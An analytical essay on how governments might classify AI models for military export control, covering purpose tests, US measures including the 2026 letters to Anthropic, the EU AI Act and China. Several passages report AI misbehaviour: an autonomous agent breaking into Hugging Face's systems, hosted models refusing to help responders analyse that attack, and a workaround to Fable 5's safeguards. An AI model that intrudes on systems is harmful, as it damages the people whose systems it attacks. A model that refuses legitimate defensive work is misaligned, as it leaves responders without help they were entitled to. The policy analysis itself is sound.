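"Quantity" is much harder to apply to AI models, because one copy of a file is as useful as a million. Biology has a milder form of this problem. Germs multiply, so a small sample can become a large stock, and the chemical treaty's one-tonne thresholds would make little sense for them. But growing germs on a large scale takes equipment and supplies, and Iraq's orders for supplies revealed that it was doing so. Copying a file leaves no comparable trace. Training compute would be a poor substitute for quantity, since military fine-tuning needs so little of it.

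One possible substitute is the breadth of the release. A team that studies detection methods can justify sharing a tank detector with fifty other research groups, who could check its results. Posting it for everyone goes beyond what that purpose requires, just as barrels of toxin go beyond what a clinic needs. But any of those groups could post the file. Researchers would also object that openness is itself a peaceful purpose, because it lets a student in a poor country check the work of a rich laboratory, and they could cite Article X as a respectable precedent.

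Field readiness is another candidate. A journalist who counts tanks in satellite pictures does not need a version of the model that tracks moving tanks in live video on a drone's small processor. If the developer builds that version, the claimed purpose does not explain the extra work. The inspectors reasoned the same way about Iraq, but from excess tonnes rather than excess engineering effort. Some of the extra work is easy to justify on other grounds, though, since civilian users also want fast models that run on cheap hardware.

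The criterion would stop very little if applied to the five example systems. The general language model (A) and the hobby autopilot (D) have obvious peaceful uses. The model tuned on military text (B) would probably pass too, because historians, reporters and army medics could use a program that explains doctrine manuals. The coding model (E) helps people repair software, so any argument would be about how widely to release it. A vehicle detector (C) would pass in a slow version for satellite photographs but fail in a version tuned to one missile's camera.

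These results depend on how strictly officials read "justification". If any conceivable peaceful use is enough, a developer can always think of one, and the rule bans nothing. If the peaceful use must explain the model's particular features, the rule can ban some models, but officials will disagree about borderline cases, as the lawyers did in 2001.

### Judging the developer's conduct

Because intent is hard to prove, Bijl and colleagues propose rating laboratories from 1 (good) to 4 (alarming) on four observable things: unjustified work with dangerous agents, supervision by leaders, negligence, and openness to outsiders. The average would put a laboratory in one of four risk tiers, and the worst tier could lead to an investigation. States might be more willing to cooperate because nobody would have to accuse a government of making weapons.

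Averaging the four scores is a flaw because it can hide a serious problem. A laboratory with excellent committees, careful records and openness to outsiders would score 1 on three counts. If it also held agents it could not justify, it would score 4 on the fourth, for an average of 1.75, close to the tier for work that is probably peaceful but a little careless. Biopreparat's managers could have produced good paperwork. The treaty also has none of the trained auditors such a system would need, as the paper acknowledges.

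A government could rate AI developers in a similar way, by examining their records of training data, their risk tests and their willingness to let outsiders check both. This would help detect a developer who is hiding a military customer, but it would reveal nothing about the people who later download the model. Even a careful, honest developer can publish something that an army finds useful.

### Is the criterion worth borrowing?

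The best argument for judging by purpose is the Convention's record. The Lieber Institute reports that the number of states suspected of having biological weapons programmes has fallen since the 1960s, and that no state has used such weapons in that time. CBW Events gives the treaty a major part of the credit. States that cheated had to do so secretly, which cost them money and probably kept their programmes smaller. The rule achieved this without stopping civil biology or needing an update for each new technique. A comparable rule for AI, unlike a list of model types or a compute threshold, would not become obsolete when a new kind of model appeared.

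Courts can also apply the criterion to individuals. American law makes it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that peaceful purposes do not reasonably justify. Prosecutors can seize records and question witnesses, which gives them evidence that treaty members lack. But such laws are broad, and prosecutors can misapply them. Federal prosecutors used the law that implements the chemical treaty against Carol Anne Bond, who had smeared irritant chemicals on the door and mailbox of her husband's lover. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not meant the law to cover such an ordinary crime.

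The treaty's record may owe more to circumstances than to its purpose-based criterion. As the forum comment points out, the Nixon administration thought biological weapons were militarily useless and gave them up before the treaty existed. Armies do not think that about AI and are buying it rapidly, so a rule that depends on states' restraint would have far less support.

Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, argues that the criterion works less well than it once did, even in biology, because disputes under it now become arguments about interpretation. It can be used to condemn a finished weapon, but it gives no guidance on the research, data and design tools that lead to one, which are the parts that resemble AI models. Giordano would keep the ban but add an annex, which members would update regularly, of agreed signs of suspicious activity based on processes and scale.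 This would add a list, although of warning signs instead of agents, and it would face the same need for consensus that has held up the working group.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared AI with chemicals, biology and encryption and found encryption the closest match, because AI and encryption are both immaterial, run on general-purpose hardware, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. If that is right, a purpose test for published models could not rely on the kind of stocks and supply orders that exposed Iraq.

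The criterion fits a hosted model better. A company that runs its own model can require customers to state their purpose, compare it with their requests, and end their access if the two don't match. For example, a customer who claims to be monitoring a ceasefire but sends live drone video and asks for the coordinates of every vehicle gives the company a reason to ask questions.

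## How have governments classed AI models so far?

Several governments have had to decide which AI software to control, review or leave alone, but none has applied the general-purpose criterion to AI models. The United States has tried four tests since 2020, two of them in the summer of 2026. The European Union and China have their own rules.

### Function: software for reading aerial pictures

In January 2020 the US Commerce Department began to control the export of one kind of software for training neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images. The software had to be "specially designed" for that training, and it also had to do four things:

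- give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect samples with and without the object of interest;
- standardize the scale, colour and rotation of the samples that contain the object;
- train a deep convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition model, to detect the object from the samples;
- use the trained network to find the object in new images by matching rotational patterns.

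Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, with an exception for US government agencies. The department's usual exemption for published software also applied, so the control did not cover open-source tools.

Apart from the words "specially designed", this was a test of what a program did, and an official could apply most of it by running the program. But the conditions were so specific that they may have fit only one product. A program that took typed commands instead of having a graphical interface failed the first condition, although many researchers work with typed commands, and one that skipped the rotation step failed the second.

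The entry also covered the training tool but not the models people made with it. Someone in Ohio could have used the listed software to train a tank detector (example C) and emailed the detector abroad without breaching this control. But a tool that helped tax offices count swimming pools from the air would have needed an export licence if it had the four features.

The department had put the software in a temporary category for items that are not yet on the regular list but may give a significant military or intelligence advantage. Entries last one year, and the department extended this one twice, to January 6, 2023. It does not appear to have extended it again. If it did not, the software is again classed with ordinary goods, which rarely need an export licence. Wassenaar members did not add a matching entry to their lists.

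### Training compute: the 2025 rule on weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that put model weights under export control for the first time. The rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). It also sorted countries into three groups for buying advanced chips and placed eighteen close allies in the most favoured group.

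The department exempted published weights, however much computing went into them, because it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed weights above the threshold if the model was less powerful than the best open-weight model, since restricting it would achieve little when a better one was free to download.

Compute is convenient to regulate because developers record it, outsiders can estimate it, and a developer knows before training begins whether a model will exceed the threshold. But compute has almost no connection with military specialization. If ChatBIT's base model was Llama 2, pretraining that base took about 600 times fewer operations than the threshold.

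A detector is much further below the threshold. Suppose it needs 10^11 operations to process a picture, and three times as many during training. A hundred training passes over 50,000 labelled pictures would then take 1.5 × 10^18 operations, about 67 million times less than the threshold. The rule would therefore have controlled a large private chatbot that helps people with homework, but not a model that only finds missile launchers.

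That was deliberate, because the rule was meant to address concerns about the most powerful general models. It therefore cannot serve as a template for withholding military systems.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, before the rule's main obligations took effect, that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department's stated reason was that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). The administration promised a replacement, but Woodward and Rogoyski found no successor framework. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a government policy of not enforcing the rule. So nobody has tested in practice how well a compute threshold works for weights.

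### Military-intelligence end use: the letters to Anthropic

Thirteen months later, the same administration placed much tighter restrictions on two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to attack computer systems. It withheld Mythos 5, a related model with stronger hacking skills, from general release. Both are general-purpose models that resemble example E, except that Anthropic has never published their weights.

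On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the letter that led it to switch off both models worldwide. Officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the method enabled a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and repair its flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a workaround.

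More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story published by iTnews.

#### The legal grounds

Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence from then on. The Commerce Department often sends such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic.

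A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation on military intelligence lets the department require an export licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, or be put to military-intelligence use there.

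Lawyers called the letter novel for several reasons. Mayer Brown found no earlier case of the department treating a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter named no listed item that the models were "required" for, and it departed from the department's own advisory opinions on foreigners' use of software on American servers. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and there would be little need for that bill if the department already had the power.

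The letter was also broader than earlier controls. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person, whatever their purpose. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, because American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the department might have been controlling. The model's weights fit export law best, but Anthropic's customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only its foreign staff. Access to the running model fits worst, for the reasons the lawyers gave. The third is the model's answers, which could count as controlled technology if they include instructions for attacking a computer system.

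If officials classified models by what they can be made to write, they would probably have to put every leading general-purpose model in the same class as a weapons blueprint. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports on tests of models from four leading American developers. The testers asked plain questions about several categories of weapon on the US Munitions List, without trying to get around any safeguards. Each model, in at least one category, gave information that an expert thought would probably count as controlled technical data. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was correct.

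#### How the matter ended

Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask for the reasons (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what criteria the department had used. They also asked whether models that anyone could download had the same skills, which is a question about marginal risk.

On June 26 Lutnick let approved American organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his warning that the list of organizations could change "at any time". Four days later the department relaxed its controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic restored worldwide access on July 1 with tighter safeguards. GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that the government lifted the controls, while S&P Global (2026) calls the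 change a partial reversal.

No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the settlement left no published standard for what had triggered the order or satisfied the government.

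Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, partly explained the decision to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global, he testified that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that such letters don't need the review by other departments that export licence applications do. Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms led some lawyers to suspect that the government had singled the company out. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking skills.

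It is hard to say which test the letters applied. Their legal ground was end use by foreign military intelligence, but officials were worried about a capability. Their text barred people by nationality, though in practice everyone lost access. No one had to show that Anthropic had designed either model for military use. This made the control much easier to impose than one based on a design test, but officials could have used the same reasoning against almost any strong coding model.

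### Openness: the federal review of frontier models

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an order setting up looser controls. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government would use a classified benchmark to measure how well new models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which ones were "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before letting other trusted partners use it. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for developing or publishing models, and it doesn't mention open weights.

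The exemption for open models came in August, when officials described the detailed framework to companies without publishing it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model had to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. People at the meetings said the framework did not clearly define the last two conditions. It also included a statement that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release.

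Only the first condition is easy to check, and the developer controls it. A company can take its model out of the review by deciding to publish the weights, which is the decision a release policy is supposed to govern.

An opinion article, Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026), defends the exemption by arguing that open and closed models have different life cycles and different relationships with the government, so identical checks would add paperwork without giving equal protection. Companies can repair hosted models after launch but cannot repair open models once they are published. This seems a better reason to examine open models earlier than to exempt them, because the 30 days before release are the only time when the government's findings could change anything.

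One example of such an examination is the test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by British and American government evaluators, who published their results on July 23, four days before the company released the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 scored 32% on a benchmark in which models try to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The best earlier open-weight model scored 24%. K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running code of its own choosing, on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20.

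The evaluators also had the models attack a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the gap between K3 and the closed models as customers use them is smaller than in this test.

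These results came from a capability test that gave a usable answer before release, but they had no legal effect. The voluntary review could not have covered K3 anyway, because it relies on the cooperation of American companies. A lobbyist told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models. Fortune (2026) noted that this excludes the models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

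The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials had told companies they were considering adding open models. On September 29 the White House announced a further executive order and an accord with industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). But the review framework was still unpublished two weeks later, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the details outsiders could not determine.

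It is also unclear how voluntary the review is for closed models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary in name only. Kessler gave some support to that view in July by telling the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's process. A company weighing whether to publish a model may face a month's review and the threat of an export order if it keeps the model closed, but neither if it publishes.

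### Purpose: the European Union's military exclusion

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI sold or used in the Union, comes closest to dividing AI by military purpose. It excludes AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private company, and whether or not the system has been modified. The Act excludes these systems mainly because EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

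A military label brings more regulation under the Wassenaar export control lists but less under the AI Act. A company selling the same vehicle detector in Europe and abroad would want officials to call it military for sale in Europe and civil for export. The legal tests also differ, because a product that civilians also use can be "specially designed for military use" but cannot be "exclusively" for military use.

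Because the Act classifies a system by its purpose throughout its life, that classification can change after release. The Act's preamble covers changes in both directions.

A system made for the army comes under the Act if somebody uses it, even temporarily, for civil, humanitarian or police work. That user must make sure it complies, unless it already does. If a border police force borrows an army's vehicle detector to watch for smugglers' trucks, the police are responsible for compliance, not the company that built it. A system offered from the start for both military and civil purposes also comes under the Act, and its provider must comply.

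In the other direction, when an army uses a civil system for military purposes, that use is excluded, but the provider's duties to its civil customers continue. This suits example A, the general language model, quite well, because an army can use the model for planning while the developer is still responsible for the version it offers to everyone else.

The AI Act's military exclusion is harder to apply once a model is published. The exclusion fits when a contractor tunes a model on doctrine manuals and delivers it to one ministry (example B). If the contractor then posts the weights for anyone to download, it can hardly claim to supply the model exclusively for military purposes. Publishing a military model would therefore tend to bring it under the Act's civil rules, whereas under many export laws publishing an item removes it from control. The civil rules were not written with weapons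 in mind, however. They mostly concern matters such as documentation, human oversight and discrimination, and they do not forbid publishing a model because it is good at finding tanks.

The exclusion refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, but the Act has separate duties for makers of general-purpose models. It does not specify whether a general-purpose model made only for an army is excluded too. Those duties apply to the most powerful models even if their weights are public. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and publishing the weights does not change that.

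The purpose test works tolerably in Europe because a system's initial classification can be corrected later. If the system's use changes, its legal status changes too, and the new user takes on the duties. Mistakes made under a rule about whether to publish weights can't be corrected in that way.

### Categories of technology: China

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a government licence. In August 2020 the government added several AI technologies to the licence-only part, including ways of recommending content based on analysis of people's data, and interfaces that let people talk to machines. Observers generally saw the first as a way to stop the Trump administration from forcing the sale of TikTok's recommendation algorithm. Each entry describes a kind of technology, and neither requires a military purpose.

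An official could argue that a chatbot's weights fall under the entry on interfaces, since that entry includes technology for understanding what a user wants. But the procedure suits ordinary sales better than online release. A company needs the government's consent before it begins serious negotiations with a foreign buyer, and a licence after it signs the contract, while posting weights online involves no negotiation or contract.

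A separate Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military and dual-use items. It also controls unlisted items when the exporter knows, or should know, that they may endanger national security or help with weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. A government that wanted to stop a release could interpret this catch-all provision broadly.

Beijing has so far not wanted to stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Webster thinks it certainly could, by law or by other means, and infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open releases bring Chinese companies users and attention abroad and undercut the prices of American rivals. Chip shortages also make it hard for these companies to serve everyone from their own computers.

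Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the policy, because identity checks and surveillance make it hard for them to reach many people online, even with AI. Attacks on Chinese computer systems with the help of a Chinese model seem a more likely trigger. The government would then again be judging models by their capabilities, but only after the damage. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that countries relying on Chinese open models as insurance against American export orders could face the same kind of decision from Beijing.

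### What an official would have to know

The measures differ in which facts decide a case, who can establish them, and whether a published model is covered at all.

| Measure | Deciding fact | Who can check it | Published models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US control on imagery software, 2020 | Special design and four technical features | Anyone with the program, except for its design history | Exempt |
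| US rule on weights, 2025 | Operations used in training | The developer; outsiders can estimate | Exempt |
| US letters to Anthropic, 2026 | The department's view of the risk | Officials only | Outside the regulations it relied on |
| US review of frontier models, 2026 | Closed weights and hacking skill | Anyone for the first; the National Security Agency for the second | Exempt, for now |
| EU AI Act | Exclusively military, defence or security purpose | Each provider and user, and it can change | Usually covered by civil rules |
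| China's export catalogue | Kind of technology | The commerce authorities | No known restriction |

Training compute and whether the weights are public are the easiest facts for outsiders to check, but neither shows whether a model has a military purpose. Purpose decides how a model is classed only in Europe, where a wrong answer leads to a compliance duty that somebody else can take over later. The 2020 control came closest to linking a checkable fact to a militarily useful function. It did so by describing one kind of tool in great detail, and a programmer could have avoided the control by removing a feature.

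None of the four American measures restricted published models, so only the older munitions rules might have kept a developer from posting any of the five example systems.

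## Would any other test work better?

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to the export lists and the recent American measures. Most of them apply one of the five tests (design, end use, end user, capability and provenance) in a new way.

### Building military models separately

Khlaaf and colleagues suggest insulating military AI from commercial models, based on the models' provenance. Commercial developers train on huge collections of web data that include personal information, which could help an army use the resulting models to identify and track people. Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that keeping weights private would prevent this, because outsiders can recover training data and some of a model's parameters by studying its answers.

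Their second argument is about traceability. Makers of safety-critical military systems have to document where every component came from, which no one can do for a model trained on anonymous web pages and the ratings of unidentified workers. An enemy could plant misleading pages in the training data or influence the raters. The US Navy's chief information officer has warned that commercial models are "not recommended for operational use cases".

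The argument about traceability is the stronger of the two. The published attacks on commercial models recovered passages of training data and parts of models, much less than a working copy, so keeping weights private still offers some protection. Khlaaf and colleagues also concede that models built only for the military would still make mistakes and could leak their data through their answers. Armies would struggle to build such models because there is too little military text for pretraining.

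Armed forces have since moved the other way, and the Pentagon has brought commercial models onto its classified networks. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that open models might become a secure base that contractors modify with classified information. This is the kind of mixing that Khlaaf and colleagues fear.

Separation is also more relevant to what armies should buy than to what developers should publish. If a government applied the concern about personal data to publication, it would have to hold back nearly every general language model, including example A.

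### Judging a system by its behaviour

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want oversight to depend on how a system behaves, not on its label or its makers' intentions. They argue that labels such as "fully autonomous" let most existing weapons escape oversight. A loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area before crashing into a target, may need human approval to attack on one mission and attack without it on another.

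One proposed test requires that a system need machine learning and use it in decisions about lethal force. This test excludes Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s that follows simple, predictable rules to home in on radar signals, but a program that only advises a commander can pass it.

This approach focuses on failures that examiners can test for, such as a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. It also protects civil research, which its proponents fear governments will restrict too broadly. They want each government to validate systems with its own staff, using standards that a voluntary international group would update.

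The criteria are hard to apply to model weights that nobody has yet built into a system, as the paper's list of 26 military systems shows. The list includes ChatBIT and Defense Llama alongside Russia's Lancet attack drone, but ChatBIT's makers built it to analyse public information and said only that they would explore command uses later. Including ChatBIT means relying on its makers' plans, which the criteria were meant to avoid.

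The criteria also leave out cyberattacks. A coding model that disables a power grid has not selected a target for lethal force.

### Measuring capability and ignoring purpose

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) proposes that AI becomes a weapon when somebody intentionally uses it to cause harm or gain a decisive advantage in conflict, or when it has the "objective immediate capability" to do so. The definition also covers AI that makes such effects substantially easier to achieve. Under the capability test, the developer's stated purpose doesn't matter.

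The definition also ignores a model's size. Gupta and Reddie argue that compute thresholds direct attention to the wrong models. Ukraine's army uses modest hardware to run models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times fewer than the smallest language models have. Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset, labels radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers so that a detector can learn to find them. Using it would not require a frontier model or a large data centre.

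To protect civil research, the paper counts a capability only if it is available immediately or after "trivial modification". A crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets does not count.

But it is hard to say what makes a modification trivial. Fine-tuning needs so little computing that nearly every modification is trivial by that measure, but many still require considerable data and labour, because somebody has to find and label pictures of missile launchers, for example. An evaluator could settle the matter by giving a skilled team a fixed budget and seeing how far it gets. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss-120b.

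The definition is also very broad. It covers psychological harm, and it can cover intelligence analysis and logistics when the advantage is decisive. A general language model can write propaganda and help plan supplies, so officials would need a threshold for each skill. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs (2025)* recommends controlling specific high-risk capabilities rather than entire models. A company that hosts its model can do this by blocking some requests, but nobody can switch off one skill in weights already downloaded. Filtering the training data comes closest to controlling a single skill in such weights, though it is untested on military subjects.

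### Who loses time when a developer withholds a model?

A capability score doesn't show who would go without the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* addresses this with a mathematical model of a laboratory that has already trained a dual-use system. It has three groups of users:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can steal weights, imitate a hosted model by training on its answers, or download a foreign one.
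- Opportunistic attackers use whatever is free and easy.
- Defenders are the many people who maintain and protect software, often with little money.

If the laboratory withholds its model, adversaries and defenders look for substitutes. Each group has a constant chance of finding one at any moment, so its average wait is one divided by its yearly rate. The baseline rates are 0.95 for adversaries, who wait about 1.05 years on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who wait about 1.43 years. Publishing the model gives each group only what it would still have lacked:

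capability added after t years = usefulness × e^(−rate × t)

The baseline usefulness is 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. After one year, publication therefore adds about 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, a small advantage for defenders. Opportunistic attackers would almost never find a substitute, so they would gain nearly all of the model's usefulness.

The author compares four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time. In the baseline case, the best policy was to give selected defenders the model about 1.7 years early and then publish it with safeguards. It scored −1.07, slightly ahead of publishing with safeguards at once (−1.11). Permanent controlled access scored −1.46, and publishing with minimal restrictions scored −1.96. The 1.7-year head start is not a recommendation, since it is close to the two-year maximum the author set.

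A head start helps only if defenders finish their repairs before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. At the baseline rates, the chance of this is about 72% for the 1.7-year head start. It would be about 7% for an eleven-day head start, the length of the gap between Kimi K3's hosted launch and the release of its weights.

None of these inputs was measured, so the paper also compares the policies under 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen of them. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of the combinations, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Controlled access, for example, was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. It did best when opportunistic misuse was severe.

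Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful. It assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, though a single foreign release could supply both on the same day, and that a substitute is either adequate or useless. The ranking also depends heavily on the benefit assigned to openness. The model is therefore more useful for showing what a reviewer should estimate than for choosing a policy. It does show why a capability threshold is incomplete, since two equally capable AI models can deserve different treatment if different people already have substitutes.

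One incident suggests that restrictions can hurt defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. The company's response team tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Nobody has compared the models under controlled conditions, so it is unclear how often such refusals happen.

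#### Armed groups

The same reasoning applies to military models. A major army can label its own pictures and train its own vehicle detector, so withholding example C would barely delay it. Armed groups without engineers, who resemble the opportunistic attackers, are the most likely to lose time.

UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, is studying this group. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines the growing risk that malicious non-state actors will get hold of open-source AI, and why policy has not kept up. It came out of a research project, described in *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (UNIDIR, 2025), with one case study on people converting commercial drones and other uncrewed vehicles for combat and another on malicious uses of open-source language models.

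Neither case requires a model specialized for military use, so a policy that withheld only such models would miss both. The first case resembles the hobby autopilot (D), and the second resembles the general language model (A). UNIDIR also points out that drones and language models spread for different reasons, because they need different amounts of computing, data, skill and money. That is a reason to doubt that one test will suit both. The project's second phase, planned for 2026, will evaluate whether export controls and arms-control measures can adapt.

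### Withholding only the military layer

A developer could publish a general model and withhold anything added for military use, such as labelled data, tuned weights, or the code that connects the model to sensors and weapons. The design test would then apply only to the additions. This suits the way many military systems are built. Scale AI, for example, built Defense Llama on a model that anyone could download. Ukraine has made a similar division for its own purposes. The foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) describes how the country chose Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, while owning the "adaptation layer".

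The approach places almost no burden on civil users, and the additions are often easier to classify than the whole model, especially when they are in a separate LoRA file. Brockmann's method of looking for a military purpose at each stage of development would also be easier to apply to a separate layer.

The weakness is that other people can make their own layer, as ChatBIT's makers did. Withholding one army's tuned weights protects any secrets in them and slows groups that can't tune a model themselves, but it would not stop a state from tuning its own. Some of the materials needed, including the MSTAR radar images, are already public.

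The value of withholding the military layer depends on how much of the system's usefulness comes from it. The code that connects a detector to a missile's steering is hard to write and has few civil uses, so keeping it secret helps a good deal. For language models, the military layer may be the less valuable part, as GPT-5's lead over Salute-LLM on defence questions suggests. The coding model (E) has no military layer to withhold, because its skill at attacking computers is the same skill that makes it useful to programmers.

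### Staying open by default

Another view is that governments should leave open models alone unless they have strong evidence of harm, partly because armed forces also benefit from these models. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* describes the possible benefits to the Pentagon.

The brief makes arguments about competition and security, but its most distinctive one is about maintenance. A military model needs retuning as conditions change, and only someone with the weights can do that. The brief compares this to the US Army's purchase of a new assault aircraft. The Army rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper than the winning one because it fell short of the requirements for open, modular design. The winning company offered full access to the technical data needed for maintenance. An army that builds on open weights can likewise replace its contractor without losing the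 model.

Later events give this argument some support. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about whether a supplier could interfere with software the military relied on. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a June 2026 presidential memorandum told national security agencies to prevent suppliers from disabling or materially changing mission systems on their own. Open weights would meet that requirement without negotiation.

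The brief calls its evidence preliminary and asks the Pentagon to collect figures on where it uses open models and what they save. It compares open and closed models mainly from an American buyer's point of view, so it doesn't weigh what rival armies gain. Chinese military units want DeepSeek's models for many of the same reasons that American buyers want open models.

Publication doesn't help all allies equally either. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized processors to run Kimi K3. A large rival can afford them more easily than a small ally can, although both can run smaller open models.

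### The five tests on the five systems

To tell whether a decision is wrong, we need to know what the right one would have been. Publishing the general language model (A) and the autopilot (D) seems right, because they have many civil uses and armies can get equivalents. If the text used to tune the tuned model (B) was already public, that model adds little to what stronger general models can do, so it should be open too.

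A version of the detector (C) fast enough to guide a drone would have few civil uses and would help groups that can't train their own, so withholding it seems right. If the coding model (E) were better at exploiting flaws than any model already open, withholding it for a while would give defenders a chance to repair their software.

The table shows what an official would decide under each test on the day of release. The end-use row applies the criteria of Simmons-Edler and colleagues, and the capability row counts only abilities that a model adds to those already available.

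| Test | A: general language model | B: model tuned on military text | C: vehicle detector | D: hobby autopilot | E: coding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Publish | Withhold (wrong restriction) | Withhold | Publish | Publish (wrong release) |
| End use | Publish | Publish (disputed) | Publish (wrong release) | Publish | Publish (wrong release) |
| End user | Withhold (wrong restriction) | Withhold (wrong restriction) | Withhold | Withhold (wrong restriction) | Withhold |
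| Capability | Publish (disputed) | Publish | Withhold | Publish (disputed) | Withhold |
| Provenance | Publish (disputed) | Withhold (wrong restriction) | Depends on who supplied the pictures | Publish | Publish (wrong release) |

The capability row has no marked errors partly because the right answers above, like the capability test, depend on what each model adds. Someone who cared more about deterring arms makers than about consequences might prefer the design row, because they think nobody should publish even a weak model if it was made for an army.

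The design test's decision on B would be correct if the field reports in the training data were secret, since the model might repeat them. But ordinary secrecy rules would already forbid releasing B, whether or not it counted as military.

B is disputed under the end-use test because ChatBIT is on the list of weapon systems. If a tuned chatbot might advise a commander on an attack, a cautious official could withhold it. By that reasoning the official should withhold A too, since commanders can ask it the same questions.

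The end-use test fails on C because the detector is not yet part of a weapon when its developer publishes it. An official could guess how it will be used, but then the decision would depend on the detector's speed and categories, which are facts about capability and design.

The end-user test cannot separate the five models. Anyone can download published weights, so if the possibility of a hostile user is enough to withhold one model, it is enough to withhold them all. That would wrongly restrict A, B and D. Releasing by default would get those three right but wrongly release C and E. That is two mistakes instead of three, but a developer can correct a wrong restriction later by publishing the weights.

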